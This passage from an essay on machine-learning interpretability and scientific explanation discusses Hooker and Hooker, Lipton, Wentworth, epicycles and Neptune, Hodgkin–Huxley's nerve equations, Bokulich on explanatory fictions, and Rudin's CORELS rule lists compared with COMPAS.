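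This answer assumes that the relation between inputs and outputs is already available. Before anyone has observed the other star's planets, there is nothing to train a network on. The statistician David Cox had made a similar objection in his published reply to Breiman. He accepted that black-box methods suit short-term forecasts, such as real-time flood warnings, but said that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. His example was how the number of cancers in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. That is a question about an intervention, and if nobody has made the change, no records show its result. Breiman agreed that in such cases it is reasonable to build a model from scientific knowledge and whatever data exist.

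Scientists can also learn from a theory which kinds of behaviour are possible. Hooker and Hooker think that predictions can usually be made without this knowledge too, but they see a possible exception in bifurcations, where a small change in conditions alters the whole pattern of behaviour. A standard example is a model of an animal population that breeds once a year. If x is this year's population as a share of a fixed maximum, next year's share is rx(1 − x), where r measures how fast the animals breed. When r is between 1 and 3, the population settles at 1 − 1/r, which is 0.655 when r is 2.9. Above 3, it stops settling there. When r is 3.2, it alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799.

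Suppose an ecologist has recorded only the levels at which populations settle, for values of r up to 2.9. A smooth curve through those records would fit perfectly and would predict a steady 0.688 at r = 3.2. But the pattern must change at r = 3, which can be worked out by algebra from the formula alone. A network trained on the changes from one year to the next might also get the alternation right, so the choice of data is part of the problem. But an ecologist who chose to record those changes would already have some idea of how populations work.

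Hooker and Hooker's own argument about bifurcations is different. Computers round numbers off, and near a bifurcation even the smallest rounding error can grow into a large one, so no program can describe the change accurately. They do not regard it as final. The argument also applies to a computer that calculates orbits from Newton's equations, so it favours interpretable models only where people can use algebra instead of numerical calculation.

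The last advantage Hooker and Hooker consider is unification. Physicists learned something deep about space and time when they reconciled mechanics with electromagnetism in the theory of relativity. Hooker and Hooker reply that a network without limits could learn all the same relations between inputs and outputs. But physicists worked out from relativity in 1905 that moving clocks run slow, and nobody measured the effect directly until 1938. A network trained on the observations of 1905 would have had no examples of it. The theory was most useful where there were no data yet, as with the new star and the X-rays.

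### The Martian's theory of gravity

Hooker and Hooker then imagine that Newton failed to find the law of gravitation but had machine learning and plenty of astronomical data. He trains a network and compares its internal states for different planets and moons. They think he would probably find a complicated set of numerical relations, perhaps hundreds of pages long when printed, rather than the inverse square law. The machine could use these relations, but no human could.

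Suppose a Martian finds those hundreds of pages comfortable. If the Martian therefore has an interpretable model of gravity, interpretability may depend only on the reader. Hooker and Hooker ask whether interpretable models contain "simply the entities and relations that we humans find sufficiently convenient to use". Replying that an interpretable model belongs to an intelligible theory does not help, because someone can then ask who finds the theory intelligible.

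They leave the question open, but other writers are less cautious. A column in Communications of the ACM argues that deep learning seems mysterious only because people cannot force its results into familiar concepts. In *On interpretability in AI*, Golubeva (2022) reports that the physicist Matthew Schwartz considers interpretable AI neither achievable nor necessary, a view with which she "maximally" disagrees.

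In the Martian case, how comfortable the pages are to read depends on the reader, but whether they are right about gravity does not. People could test whether the pages are right without reading them, by asking the Martian how long the earth's year would be if the sun had twice its mass and the earth followed a circular orbit at its present distance. The correct answer is 258 days. If the Martian can use the pages to answer questions like this, they contain the same knowledge as Newton's law in a clumsier notation. If the Martian can answer only for arrangements like those in the data, then Newton's law contains something the pages lack, however comfortable the Martian finds them.

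Hooker and Hooker remain realists because they think knowing what exists has value in itself. People want to know what the cosmos consists of and how living things work, even when the answer improves no prediction. This is a good reason to want more than prediction alone, but it is a weaker defence of the models people now call interpretable, because wanting to know what exists doesn't show that a readable model can tell us.

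### Whether the readable models are readable

The convenience thesis assumes that people can at least tell which models they find easy to follow. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the usual belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are easier to follow than deep networks. He separates three things that people might mean:

- *Simulatability*: a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
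- *Decomposability*: every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example that it will always reach a single best solution.

Linear models clearly have the advantage in algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with enough terms is harder to work through than a small network. And for a linear model to match a deep network's accuracy, engineers often have to replace the raw measurements with elaborate constructed inputs, which are themselves hard to understand.

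Even a short linear formula can mislead. Lipton notes that the weight for vaccination in a formula for flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes things like old age. Here is an invented example with 2,000 people:

| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Not vaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
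| All | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. But a linear formula with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of plus 1.2 percentage points, because most of the vaccinated people are old. Adding age as an input changes the weight to minus 6. Both formulas are easy to read, but a reader who relied on the first to learn what vaccines do would conclude that they raise the risk.

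Lipton wants people who call a model interpretable to specify what they mean, but he does not conclude that interpretability is an illusion. He also concedes that linear models seem to have a better record than deep networks in the study of nature, though he knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, raises a similar doubt about causal diagrams. In a well-known example, arrows run from the season to rain and to the use of a lawn sprinkler, from both of these to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. The diagram looks clear, but the mathematics does not use the words, and replacing them all with random strings would not change any calculation. The same arrows could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how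 sleep affects the next day's work.

Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its variables to things in the world. Labeling a variable "rain" does not ensure that it tracks rain, and checking whether it does is the same kind of problem as checking whether a neural network unit responds to trees. He even sees an advantage in networks, because unnamed units make people's ignorance obvious, while a reassuring name can hide it.

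The diagram has some content even without its labels. It implies that once the two middle variables are held fixed, the first makes no further difference to the fourth, and researchers could test this for the pavement or for sleep. Wentworth accepts that causal models are useful but argues that they don't show what their variables stand for.

Several people who commented on Wentworth's post thought its title was too strong. One asked readers to compare two solutions to the same problem, a probabilistic program with M unlabelled parameters and a deep network with N. The program is obviously easier to interpret if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but nobody can interpret either if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion. On this view, the methods differ in how many parameters they need, which can matter a lot for small problems but hardly at all for very large ones.

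Another commenter described a program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. Anyone can see in advance that it will fail in autumn, so the commenter considered it interpretable. Wentworth disagreed, because people who took its output to mean "tree" would make mistakes. The commenter used "interpretable" to mean that people can follow the calculation, which depends on the people, whereas Wentworth used it to mean that a variable corresponds to something in the world, regardless of who is interpreting it.

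### The same formula for a beam and for an exam

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, use a thought experiment to show that a short formula can be easy to follow and still give no understanding. One end of a beam is fixed, and a force F pushes on the other end and moves it by a distance u. A program that searches data for simple equations finds that

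u = aF − bF².

They then keep the formula but let F be the hours a student spends preparing for a test and u the student's score relative to the average. The table uses invented values, a = 2 and b = 0.05.

| F | u | Beam | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 newtons move the end 15 mm | 10 hours give 15 marks above average |
| 20 | 20 | 20 newtons move it 20 mm | 20 hours give 20 marks above average |
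| 30 | 15 | A harder push moves it less | More study gives a lower mark |
| 50 | −25 | The end moves towards the push | 50 hours give 25 marks below average |

The curve peaks at F = a/2b, which is 20. An engineer recognises aF as ordinary elasticity, where twice the force produces twice the movement, and −bF² as the stiffening of a beam that has bent a long way. The engineer also knows that pushing harder does not make a beam bend less, and so disregards the formula above 20 newtons. Nobody can say what the two terms stand for in the student's case. The fall after 20 hours might also be an artefact of the formula, or it might reflect exhaustion, or struggling students might study longest. The formula is equally short in both cases, but people already know more about the beam than about the student.

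Rowan and Doostan find three meanings of "interpretable" in research on programs that discover equations. Sparsity means an equation is short and uses familiar functions. Transparency means a person can see from the equation how it behaves over a wide range of inputs. Mechanism means its terms have a known physical meaning. All 16 works they classify rely on sparsity, and only two also refer to mechanism. The formula in the table is sparse and transparent in both uses, but it describes a mechanism only for the beam.

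They argue that science needs a model's meaning to be mechanistic. By their definition, a learned model is interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies a measured part of a model derived that way. A long formula can therefore qualify. For example, the formula for the energy a rubbery material stores when it stretches might fill a page, but an engineer still knows what the formula as a whole represents.

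A short formula can also fail to qualify, as Kepler's third law did for almost 70 years. Kepler found by 1619 that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the sun (strictly, half the long axis of its orbit). He could not say why. Newton's mechanics supplies the reason, which is easiest to see for a circular orbit. The sun, of mass M, pulls a planet of mass m with a force of GMm/r², and keeping the planet on its circle takes a force of 4π²mr/T². Setting these equal gives

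T² = (4π²/GM)r³.

The planet's mass cancels out, and the previously unexplained constant in Kepler's law turns out to depend on the sun's mass. An astronomer can now calculate the periods of planets around a heavier star, which Kepler's law alone does not allow. Rowan and Doostan still see a use for sparsity, since a later derivation is more likely to produce a short equation than a page of network weights.

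Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, accept more of the convenience thesis. They hold that machine-learned models differ from older physical models only in size, and that users decide what counts as interpretable. But they call a model "explainable" only if people can connect it to existing knowledge of its target, and they think a scientific discovery needs both interpretability and explainability. For instance, astronomers describe the density of the dark matter around galaxies with a short formula and understand how each parameter changes the shape of the density curve, but they cannot explain why it has that shape.

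Convenience does matter for the basic principles, which Rowan and Doostan's definition makes uninterpretable because there is nothing more basic from which to derive them. They say that a hard-earned familiarity with ideas such as force and energy takes the place of interpreting them, and that different fields treat different principles as basic. They even allow that scientists might someday accept neural networks as basic objects of understanding, although they know of no research community that is trying to. So familiarity does affect where people stop asking why. Christiaan Huygens, who was not used to the idea of gravitational attraction, found it absurd, but he could still have checked that Kepler's law follows from it.

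## The reply that explaining requires finding causes and mechanisms

Astronomers could predict the positions of the planets for about 1,500 years before anyone knew why the planets move as they do. They used models like the ones Ptolemy built in the second century, in which a planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle. Anyone who thinks that explaining means finding causes has to say what Newton's theory has that these models lack. It can't be a good fit to the data, because circles can fit almost any motion.

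### Why circles fit almost anything

A complex number x + iy can stand for a point x units across and y units up. A point that goes steadily round a circle of radius r is then at re^{iωt} at time t, where ω is its rate of turning. Putting circles on circles means adding such terms:

z(t) = c₀ + c₁e^{iωt} + c₂e^{2iωt} + c₋₁e^{−iωt} + …

Here c₀ sets the position of the centre of the arrangement, and each of the other constants sets the radius and starting angle of one circle. The c₂ circle turns twice per orbit, and the c₋₁ circle turns once in the opposite direction.

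Mars really follows an ellipse, and moves faster when it is closer to the sun. For an ellipse with half its long axis equal to a and a small eccentricity ε (0.093 for Mars), the largest terms are

z(t) ≈ a(−3ε/2 + e^{iωt} + (ε/2)e^{2iωt}),

with the sun at zero. This is one large circle, centred a little away from the sun, that carries one small circle. More circles soon reduce the error.

| Circles | Largest error in Mars's position | In kilometres |
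|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% of a | 11.6 million |
| 2 | 0.47% of a | 1.1 million |
| 4 | 0.03% of a | 76,000 |

The method works for any smooth path that closes on itself. We can find the circle that turns n times per orbit by multiplying z(t) by e^{−inωt} and averaging over one orbit. The multiplication is like watching the path from a platform that also turns n times per orbit. That circle stands still when seen from the platform, while every other circle makes a whole number of turns and averages to zero. The average is therefore cₙ.

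On a smooth path, the fast circles are small. If A is the largest acceleration on the path, integrating by parts twice shows that the size of cₙ is at most A/(n²ω²). So if we leave out every circle that turns more than N times in either direction, no point on the path moves by more than 2A/(Nω²), and we can make this bound as small as we like by choosing a large enough N.

Epicycles can fit paths that no planet follows. In *Wooster Epicycles*, physicists at the College of Wooster trace a letter W with 100 circles. If Mars had moved along a W, an astronomer with enough circles could have fitted that too, so fitting its actual path is no evidence that the circles have anything to do with why Mars moves. Ptolemy used only a few circles for each planet, so his models could at least turn out wrong.

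In *Teaching and Fourier Series* (2022), the physicist Peter Coles accepts that there is, in a sense, nothing very wrong with epicycles. He prefers the formula for an ellipse, which he thinks carries a deeper physical understanding, but he judges theories largely by their economy. If two theories predict equally well, the better one is the one that is shorter to write down. On that view, Newton's theory is better than epicycles mainly because it is shorter.

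### The discovery of Neptune

By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from the path astronomers calculated from the pull of the sun and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was also pulling on Uranus, and worked backwards from the drift to where that planet should be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched there from the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place.

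An astronomer who worked only with circles could have fitted the drift by adding a few more, and would have had no reason to look for another planet. But in Newton's theory, the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies determine their paths, so the drift had to come from a missing body, a wrong measurement or a fault in the theory itself.

Le Verrier was also lucky. He put Neptune's average distance from the sun at about 36 times the earth's, when it is really 30, and in other decades the orbit he calculated would have pointed observers to the wrong part of the sky. But he was right that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus.

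### Asking what would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward has a general test for the advantage that Newton's theory had here. According to Bokulich's *Models and Explanation* (2017), Woodward requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have changed if the factors it cites had been different. Newton's theory passes because it implies that if Neptune had twice its mass, it would disturb Uranus about twice as much.

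The circles do badly by this standard. Anyone can double c₂ in the formula and draw the new curve, but nobody can say what change to the solar system would double that circle and leave the others alone. A neural network trained on orbits might have the same defect, however well it predicts.

Woodward's test also deals with the flagpole and its shadow. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but changing the shadow by shining a lamp on the ground leaves the pole the same height. Woodward counts a dependence as explanatory only if it holds under an intervention, so the pole's height explains the shadow and not the reverse.

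### Models of mechanisms

Carl Craver argues that showing what a phenomenon depends on is not enough to explain it. A model must also describe the mechanism behind the phenomenon, and one that describes only the phenomenon does not explain it, however accurate it is. Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this into a test for mathematical models in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. Thompson sets out the test's two conditions in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts of the mechanism or to how those parts fit together, and the causal relations between the variables must correspond to what the parts do to one another.

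The test does not require a model to include everything, but Kaplan wrote that more accurate and detailed models explain better. Michael Strevens, who also thinks that explanations have to be causal, would disagree. In his view, one should start with the full causal story and remove every detail that the outcome doesn't depend on. An explanation of Uranus's drift would keep Neptune's mass and orbit but omit its storms and chemistry, and it would be better without them.

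Strevens's rule works less well when the false part of a model seems indispensable. Bokulich describes Robert Batterman's example of water dripping from a tap. Liquids of different thickness, from taps of different widths, all take the same shape as the drop breaks off. Physicists explain this by treating the liquid as continuous, with no molecules, and the explanation relies on a singularity that exists only in the continuous model. If Batterman is right, a description of every molecule would not explain why all the drops look alike. Strevens could reply that the shared shape shows a truth about real liquids, which is that molecular details make no difference to it. This reply justifies leaving the molecules out, but it doesn't explain why the model needs the singularity.

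### Hodgkin and Huxley's nerve

The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse are a harder case than either epicycles or gravity, because they fitted extremely well and nobody then knew what the membrane of a nerve contained. Hodgkin and Huxley worked on a squid's giant nerve fibre, which is wide enough to take an electrode inside it. During an impulse sodium ions rush into the fibre, and then potassium ions flow out and restore the resting voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, described the total current through the membrane as

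I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_l(V − V_l).

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the currents of potassium, sodium and a small leak, and each is a conductance (how easily the ions cross) multiplied by the voltage that drives them. The quantities n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and rise and fall at rates that depend only on the voltage. For example,

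dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where α and β are curves that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their measurements.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because the potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. When n rises from 0 to 0.18, n⁴ reaches only 0.001. When n falls from 1 to 0.82 in the same time, n⁴ loses 55% of its value. They pictured four similar particles that must all be in position before potassium can cross, with n as the proportion in position, but warned that this picture was unlikely to be correct. They added that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but was not worth the trouble.

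All the constants came from experiments in which an electronic circuit, the voltage clamp, held the membrane at a chosen voltage while they measured the current. They then calculated what the membrane would do with the clamp off. The equations gave an impulse of nearly the right shape, which travelled at 18.8 metres per second, against a measured 21.2. The equations also reproduced an odd effect. If someone makes the inside of a resting fibre more negative for a while, which should keep it quiet, and then stops, the fibre fires. In the equations, the extra negative voltage lowers the potassium conductance and makes more of the sodium conductance available. Both changes outlast the extra voltage, so when it ends, more sodium enters than potassium leaves.

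By Woodward's standard this is impressive, since nobody had adjusted the equations to fit such cases. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, and they thought equations of a very different form would probably have done as well. They had already seen a wrong mechanism fit some of the data. Their earlier theory, that a negatively charged molecule carries each sodium ion across the membrane, agreed reasonably well with the sodium current measured just after a change of voltage. But it also implied that a large current in the opposite direction would flow first, and the experiments showed none.

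Craver concludes that the 1952 model describes the impulse without explaining it. That seems too harsh. Hodgkin and Huxley claimed to have established that voltage-driven changes in the membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium are enough to explain the impulse. Their model explains why the fibre fires, but it describes how voltage changes the permeability without explaining why.

Biologists later found that the ions pass through channels, proteins with a pore that opens and closes. Hodgkin and Huxley had pointed out that any charged particles moving in the membrane would produce a small current of their own, but they could not detect one. Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla did in 1973. In 1991 Roderick MacKinnon showed that a potassium channel of this type has four subunits, much as the fourth power in the potassium equation suggested. The sodium equation matched the mechanism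 less well. Its m³h suggests three particles that open the channel and a separate one that blocks it, but the sodium channel has four similar sections, and the blocking depends partly on the opening. Both equations had fitted the data well in 1952, so the fit could not show which one described the mechanism more accurately.

Craver has since co-written a more forgiving account, *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, with Colaço, Poldrack and others. They argue that single models rarely give complete explanations, and that it is better to ask how much explanatory information a model conveys. They say that explaining the nerve impulse probably takes several models, including one of the structure of the channels and another of the membrane's voltage. Each should be judged by whether it is accurate about the features that scientists attribute to the real system.

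### An explanation without the parts

Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, objects that some good explanations of nerve cells do not describe a mechanism at all. Cells with very different channels can respond to a steady current in the same way. In one large group, Class I, firing begins at a very low rate and speeds up smoothly as the current increases. Neuroscientists explain this by showing that mathematical models of all these cells reduce, near the point where firing begins, to a single simple model. One way to write it is

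dx/dt = x² + I,

where I is the current above the threshold, in suitable units. The cell fires each time x runs off to infinity and starts again from the other side, which takes a time of π/√I. Four times the current therefore doubles the rate of firing, whichever channels the cell has.

The variable x does not stand for any identifiable part, so the model fails Kaplan and Craver's test. Ross quotes them as saying that models explain "to the extent, and only to the extent" that they reveal causal structure. The simple model does reveal some, because the current is a cause and the model shows what changing it would do. The example therefore counts strongly against requiring every variable to stand for a part, but not against requiring a model to reveal causes. For similar reasons, Cao and Yamins propose a looser version of the test in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), under which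 some neural networks count as mechanistic models of the brain.

### Newton's theory is false too

A defender of the mimicry thesis can answer that Newton's theory is just another false model. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves round the sun faster than Newton's theory allows, even after he had included the pull of the other planets. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds a century. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the error would take about three million years to add up to a full turn. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, as he had for Uranus, but this time nobody found one. Einstein's general theory of relativity removed the discrepancy in 1915. It adds an angle of

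6πGM/(c²a(1 − ε²))

to each orbit, where M is the sun's mass and c is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, and 415 orbits a century make 43.

With enough circles, an astronomer could have fitted Mercury's motion more closely than Newton's theory did. So the mechanist should not have claimed that Newton's advantage was accuracy, though Mercury gives us no reason to return to circles. Its case also shows that a theory can lead astronomers to a real planet, as Newton's did with Neptune, and to an imaginary one, as it did with Vulcan.

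General relativity creates a deeper difficulty because it does away with the gravitational force. Mass curves space and time, and the planets follow the curvature. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, points out that oceanographers still use that force to explain the tides. The moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side, which raises two bulges of water. The sun does the same about half as strongly, since this effect falls with the cube of the distance. At new and full moon the two effects add up and produce the largest tides. Bokulich searched the *Journal of Physical Oceanography* and found no article on tides that mentions general relativity. If an explanation had to be right about what gravity is, this account would not explain the tides.

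### Whether mechanisms are only more models

Defenders of the imitation view can also reply that people can describe a mechanism only by making a model of it. A textbook shows an ion channel as a drawing, and a chemist's simulation of the same protein may treat its atoms as balls on springs. If so, explaining something by its mechanism would just replace one imitation with a more detailed one.

Craver can avoid this because he holds that an explanation, in the most basic sense, is the mechanism itself, not an account of it. Bokulich thinks that if this were right, the way people talk about explanations would make no sense. People call explanations good or bad and say that scientists achieve them, but sodium ions are neither good nor bad and are not an achievement. She cites Cory Wright's example of a man whose hearing was damaged by loud noise, in which the noise caused the damage but only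 a person can explain it.

Bokulich is probably right about the word, but the mechanist doesn't need Craver's use of it. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks sodium channels and stops nerve impulses, whatever model of the channel a biologist prefers. Every description of the channel is a model, and some of these models give wrong predictions of what the poison will do.

### Explaining with orbits that do not exist

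Bokulich's own view gives the mimicry thesis more support, although she is a realist and thinks that most fictions explain nothing. In *Explanatory Fictions*, Bokulich (2009) argues that a model can explain using things that scientists know do not exist. The model must correctly show how the outcome depends on other things, and scientists need independent grounds for trusting it in the case at hand.

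Bohr's model of the atom is one of her examples. It gives an electron on its nth orbit an energy of

E = −13.6 Z²/n² electronvolts,

where Z is the charge of the nucleus. In hydrogen, Z is 1, and a drop from the third orbit to the second releases 1.89 electronvolts, which is the energy of hydrogen's red light. A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons has Z = 2, so every energy should be four times as large. When a critic objected that the measured ratio was nearer 4.0016, Bohr let the nucleus move a little instead of holding it still and obtained that figure. The philosopher Peter Vickers treats the success with helium as a case that realists have to account for, because the electrons in these atoms do not follow orbits.

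Physicists still use such orbits in explanations. When they place atoms in a strong magnetic field, they find a series of peaks in the spectrum. Each peak corresponds to a path on which an electron, if it obeyed Newton's laws, would leave the nucleus and return to it. The physicists who reported this said that the paths explain the peaks, even though they knew that quantum mechanics rules the paths out.

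Nguyen (2020), in *Do fictions explain?*, replies by separating two questions. The first is why the tides are larger at new moon. The answer is that tides depend on the positions of the sun, moon and earth. The force model is correct about those positions and about the dependence, so this answer contains no falsehood. The second question is why tides depend on those positions. The answer "because of a gravitational force" is wrong, unless "force" loosely means whatever actually causes the dependence, in which case the model is no longer a fiction.

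The same distinction applies to Bohr's atom. Replacing a hydrogen nucleus with a helium one changes a real atom, and the model gives the right result. Bokulich also credits the model with showing how the spectrum would change if the orbits were elliptical instead of circular. Nguyen objects that this is a question about the model, since atoms have no orbits to reshape. His reply succeeds against the idea that a fiction explains by being false. But it also allows a model with the wrong inner parts to explain why an outcome occurred, which strict mechanists wanted to rule out.

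### Whether matching interventions is still imitation

Someone who holds the mimicry thesis could accept all this and say that a model that matches its target under interventions is just a better imitation that covers more situations. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations lend this some support. The voltage clamp is an intervention, because it holds the membrane's voltage at a set value. But the model explains even though the curves for its rates α and β were fitted to the results and not derived from a theory of the membrane, just as astronomers fitted circles to the motions of the planets without a theory of gravity.

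But it did so only because the curves were fitted to the right kind of data. A record of undisturbed impulses, however long, can't settle what happens when someone blocks the sodium current but not the potassium current, because models that disagree about this could reproduce the record equally well. Tetrodotoxin does this in a real nerve, and setting g_Na to zero does it in the equations. By contrast, no change anyone could make to the solar system would correspond to removing one epicycle from a model of it.

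This makes matching interventions a different achievement from mimicry, which involves no claim about how the target produces its behaviour. Saying that the sodium term can be removed while the potassium term stays does make such a claim, and it could have been false. One could still call the model an imitation, but it would be an imitation of the causes, which is what the mechanist asked for.

The step from interventions to inner parts is more a matter of degree. As with the sorting programs, a model can match a nerve at one level and differ from it at lower levels, and how far down an explanation should go depends on what someone wants to know. A doctor can explain why a local anaesthetic stops pain by saying that it blocks the sodium current, but a chemist who wants to design a better anaesthetic needs to know the shape of the pore.

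## The case that simple algorithms give a better kind of understanding

Someone who explains a nerve can always go down another level, from currents to channels and from channels to atoms. An explanation of a short list of rules can be complete, because anyone who has read the rules knows everything about how the list arrives at its answers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) bases her case for simple models on this difference. Interpretable models, she writes, "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". A separate account of a black box can be wrong, but a readable model can't differ from its own account because the two are the same thing.

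Rudin's claim is about understanding a model, which she distinguishes from explaining how the world works. Her claim is therefore narrower than the mechanist's, but also harder to dispute.

### Three rules for predicting rearrest

Many American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score draws on more than 130 facts about the defendant, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin sets it against this list:

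1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply the list and see what would change its prediction. It predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a 20-year-old woman with the same record, or for the same man once he turns 21. A defendant who objects to being judged by age and sex knows which rule to challenge.

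The list looks like something a person made up, but an algorithm called CORELS found it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed the algorithm to find the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in a list. At 0.005, which Angelino and colleagues used for several of their example lists, an extra rule has to correct at least 32 of the 6,217 training cases to lower the total of error and penalties. CORELS eliminates most candidate lists without testing them one by one, and proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total. If the best list is inaccurate, people know that the inaccuracy comes from using short lists, not from a poor search.

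Angelino and colleagues used the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. They divided the records into ten parts, learned a list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Predict that nobody is rearrested | 54% |
| COMPAS | 66.0% |
| CORELS, average of the ten lists | 66.5% |

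The half-point difference amounts to three or four people in a test group of about 690, and both scores varied by almost two points from group to group, so the methods are equally accurate. Neither is very accurate, since each misclassifies about one person in three. The ten lists also differed slightly, with some including a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences.

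Short lists also leave less room for data-entry errors. Rudin points out that clerks make typing errors when they enter the facts for COMPAS. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences.

Secrecy adds to the problem. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, had to reconstruct part of COMPAS from its outputs to learn how it treats age. They concluded that the score does not seem to depend linearly on age, although its creator had stated that it does. They also found that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by the measure that the news organisation ProPublica had used to accuse COMPAS of racial bias. This matters for readable models too, because two of the three CORELS rules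 mention age, although CORELS never chose a rule that mentioned race, even when race was available to it. Someone has to run the rules on real records to find out how their mistakes fall on different racial groups, because reading them does not reveal this.

COMPAS is a less suitable comparison than it seems, because it isn't a neural network and apparently isn't very complicated. Rudin says that experts designed it by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could interpret it if the company published it. So the comparison mainly shows that courts gain no accuracy by accepting a secret formula. The rule lists also matched random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the same data, and this is better evidence about complexity. Angelino and colleagues warn that the lists are not causal models. For example, the first rule predicts arrests among young men but doesn't explain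 why the police arrest them.

### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin defends simple models by appealing to the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Her argument does not rely on nature itself being simple. The Rashomon set is her term for the models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best. If the set is large and its members differ a lot, it probably includes one that people can follow. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and says only that she suspects large Rashomon sets are common.

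An invented example shows how this can happen. A bank knows two facts about each of 400 borrowers, and these facts divide them into four groups of 100.

| Missed a payment before | Home | Number who default | Most accurate prediction | Prediction from one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Rents | 80 | Default | Default |
| Yes | Owns | 48 | Repay | Default |
| No | Rents | 20 | Repay | Repay |
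| No | Owns | 52 | Default | Repay |

The most accurate model is right about 264 borrowers (66%), while the single rule "predict default if the borrower has missed a payment" is right about 256 (64%). Home owners are so unpredictable here that a model's predictions for them barely affect its accuracy, so a simpler model can be almost as accurate. Of the 16 ways to assign predictions to the four groups, four are within two percentage points of the best.

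The room for a simple model disappears if the outcomes become predictable. Suppose that only 2 of the owners who have missed a payment default, while 98 of the owners who haven't missed one do. The best model is then right for 89% of borrowers and the single rule for 41%. So the argument works best for noisy outcomes such as rearrest, default or illness, as Rudin later stressed in her essay on Breiman. It gives less reason to expect a simple model to work where the right answer is almost certain, as when a person looks at a clear photograph of a dog.

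The example also shows how a simple rule can mislead people while losing little accuracy. In the original table, missed payments make a huge difference among renters (80 defaults against 20) and almost none among owners (48 against 52). The single rule ignores this and is only two points less accurate, but anyone who took it as a description of borrowers would think that missed payments matter equally for everyone, even if they understood the rule completely. If several models predict about equally well, choosing the most readable one is a matter of convenience, as the mimicry thesis holds.

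Rudin's own experience suggests that readability can nevertheless help people learn about the world indirectly. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But because the researchers could interpret the results, they discovered errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had. At the end of the project, the most accurate models were simple.

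### What makes a model easy to follow

Linear models and decision trees are the usual examples of readable models, but Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, finds that people understand them in different ways. A linear model adds up a separate contribution from each input. If a formula for flat prices adds 3,000 for each square metre, ten extra square metres add 30,000 to the price of any flat, whatever its size or location, so someone who has seen how the formula works for one flat knows how it works for all of them.

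A decision tree offers no such shortcut. It uses questions to divide the possible flats into regions and assigns one price to each, and knowing the price in one region doesn't help to predict the price in the next. People understand a tree from the top down, by following how the questions divide the possibilities. Räz looked for a mathematical property that would explain why both kinds of model are readable and did not find one. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, such as "every flat costs 200,000".

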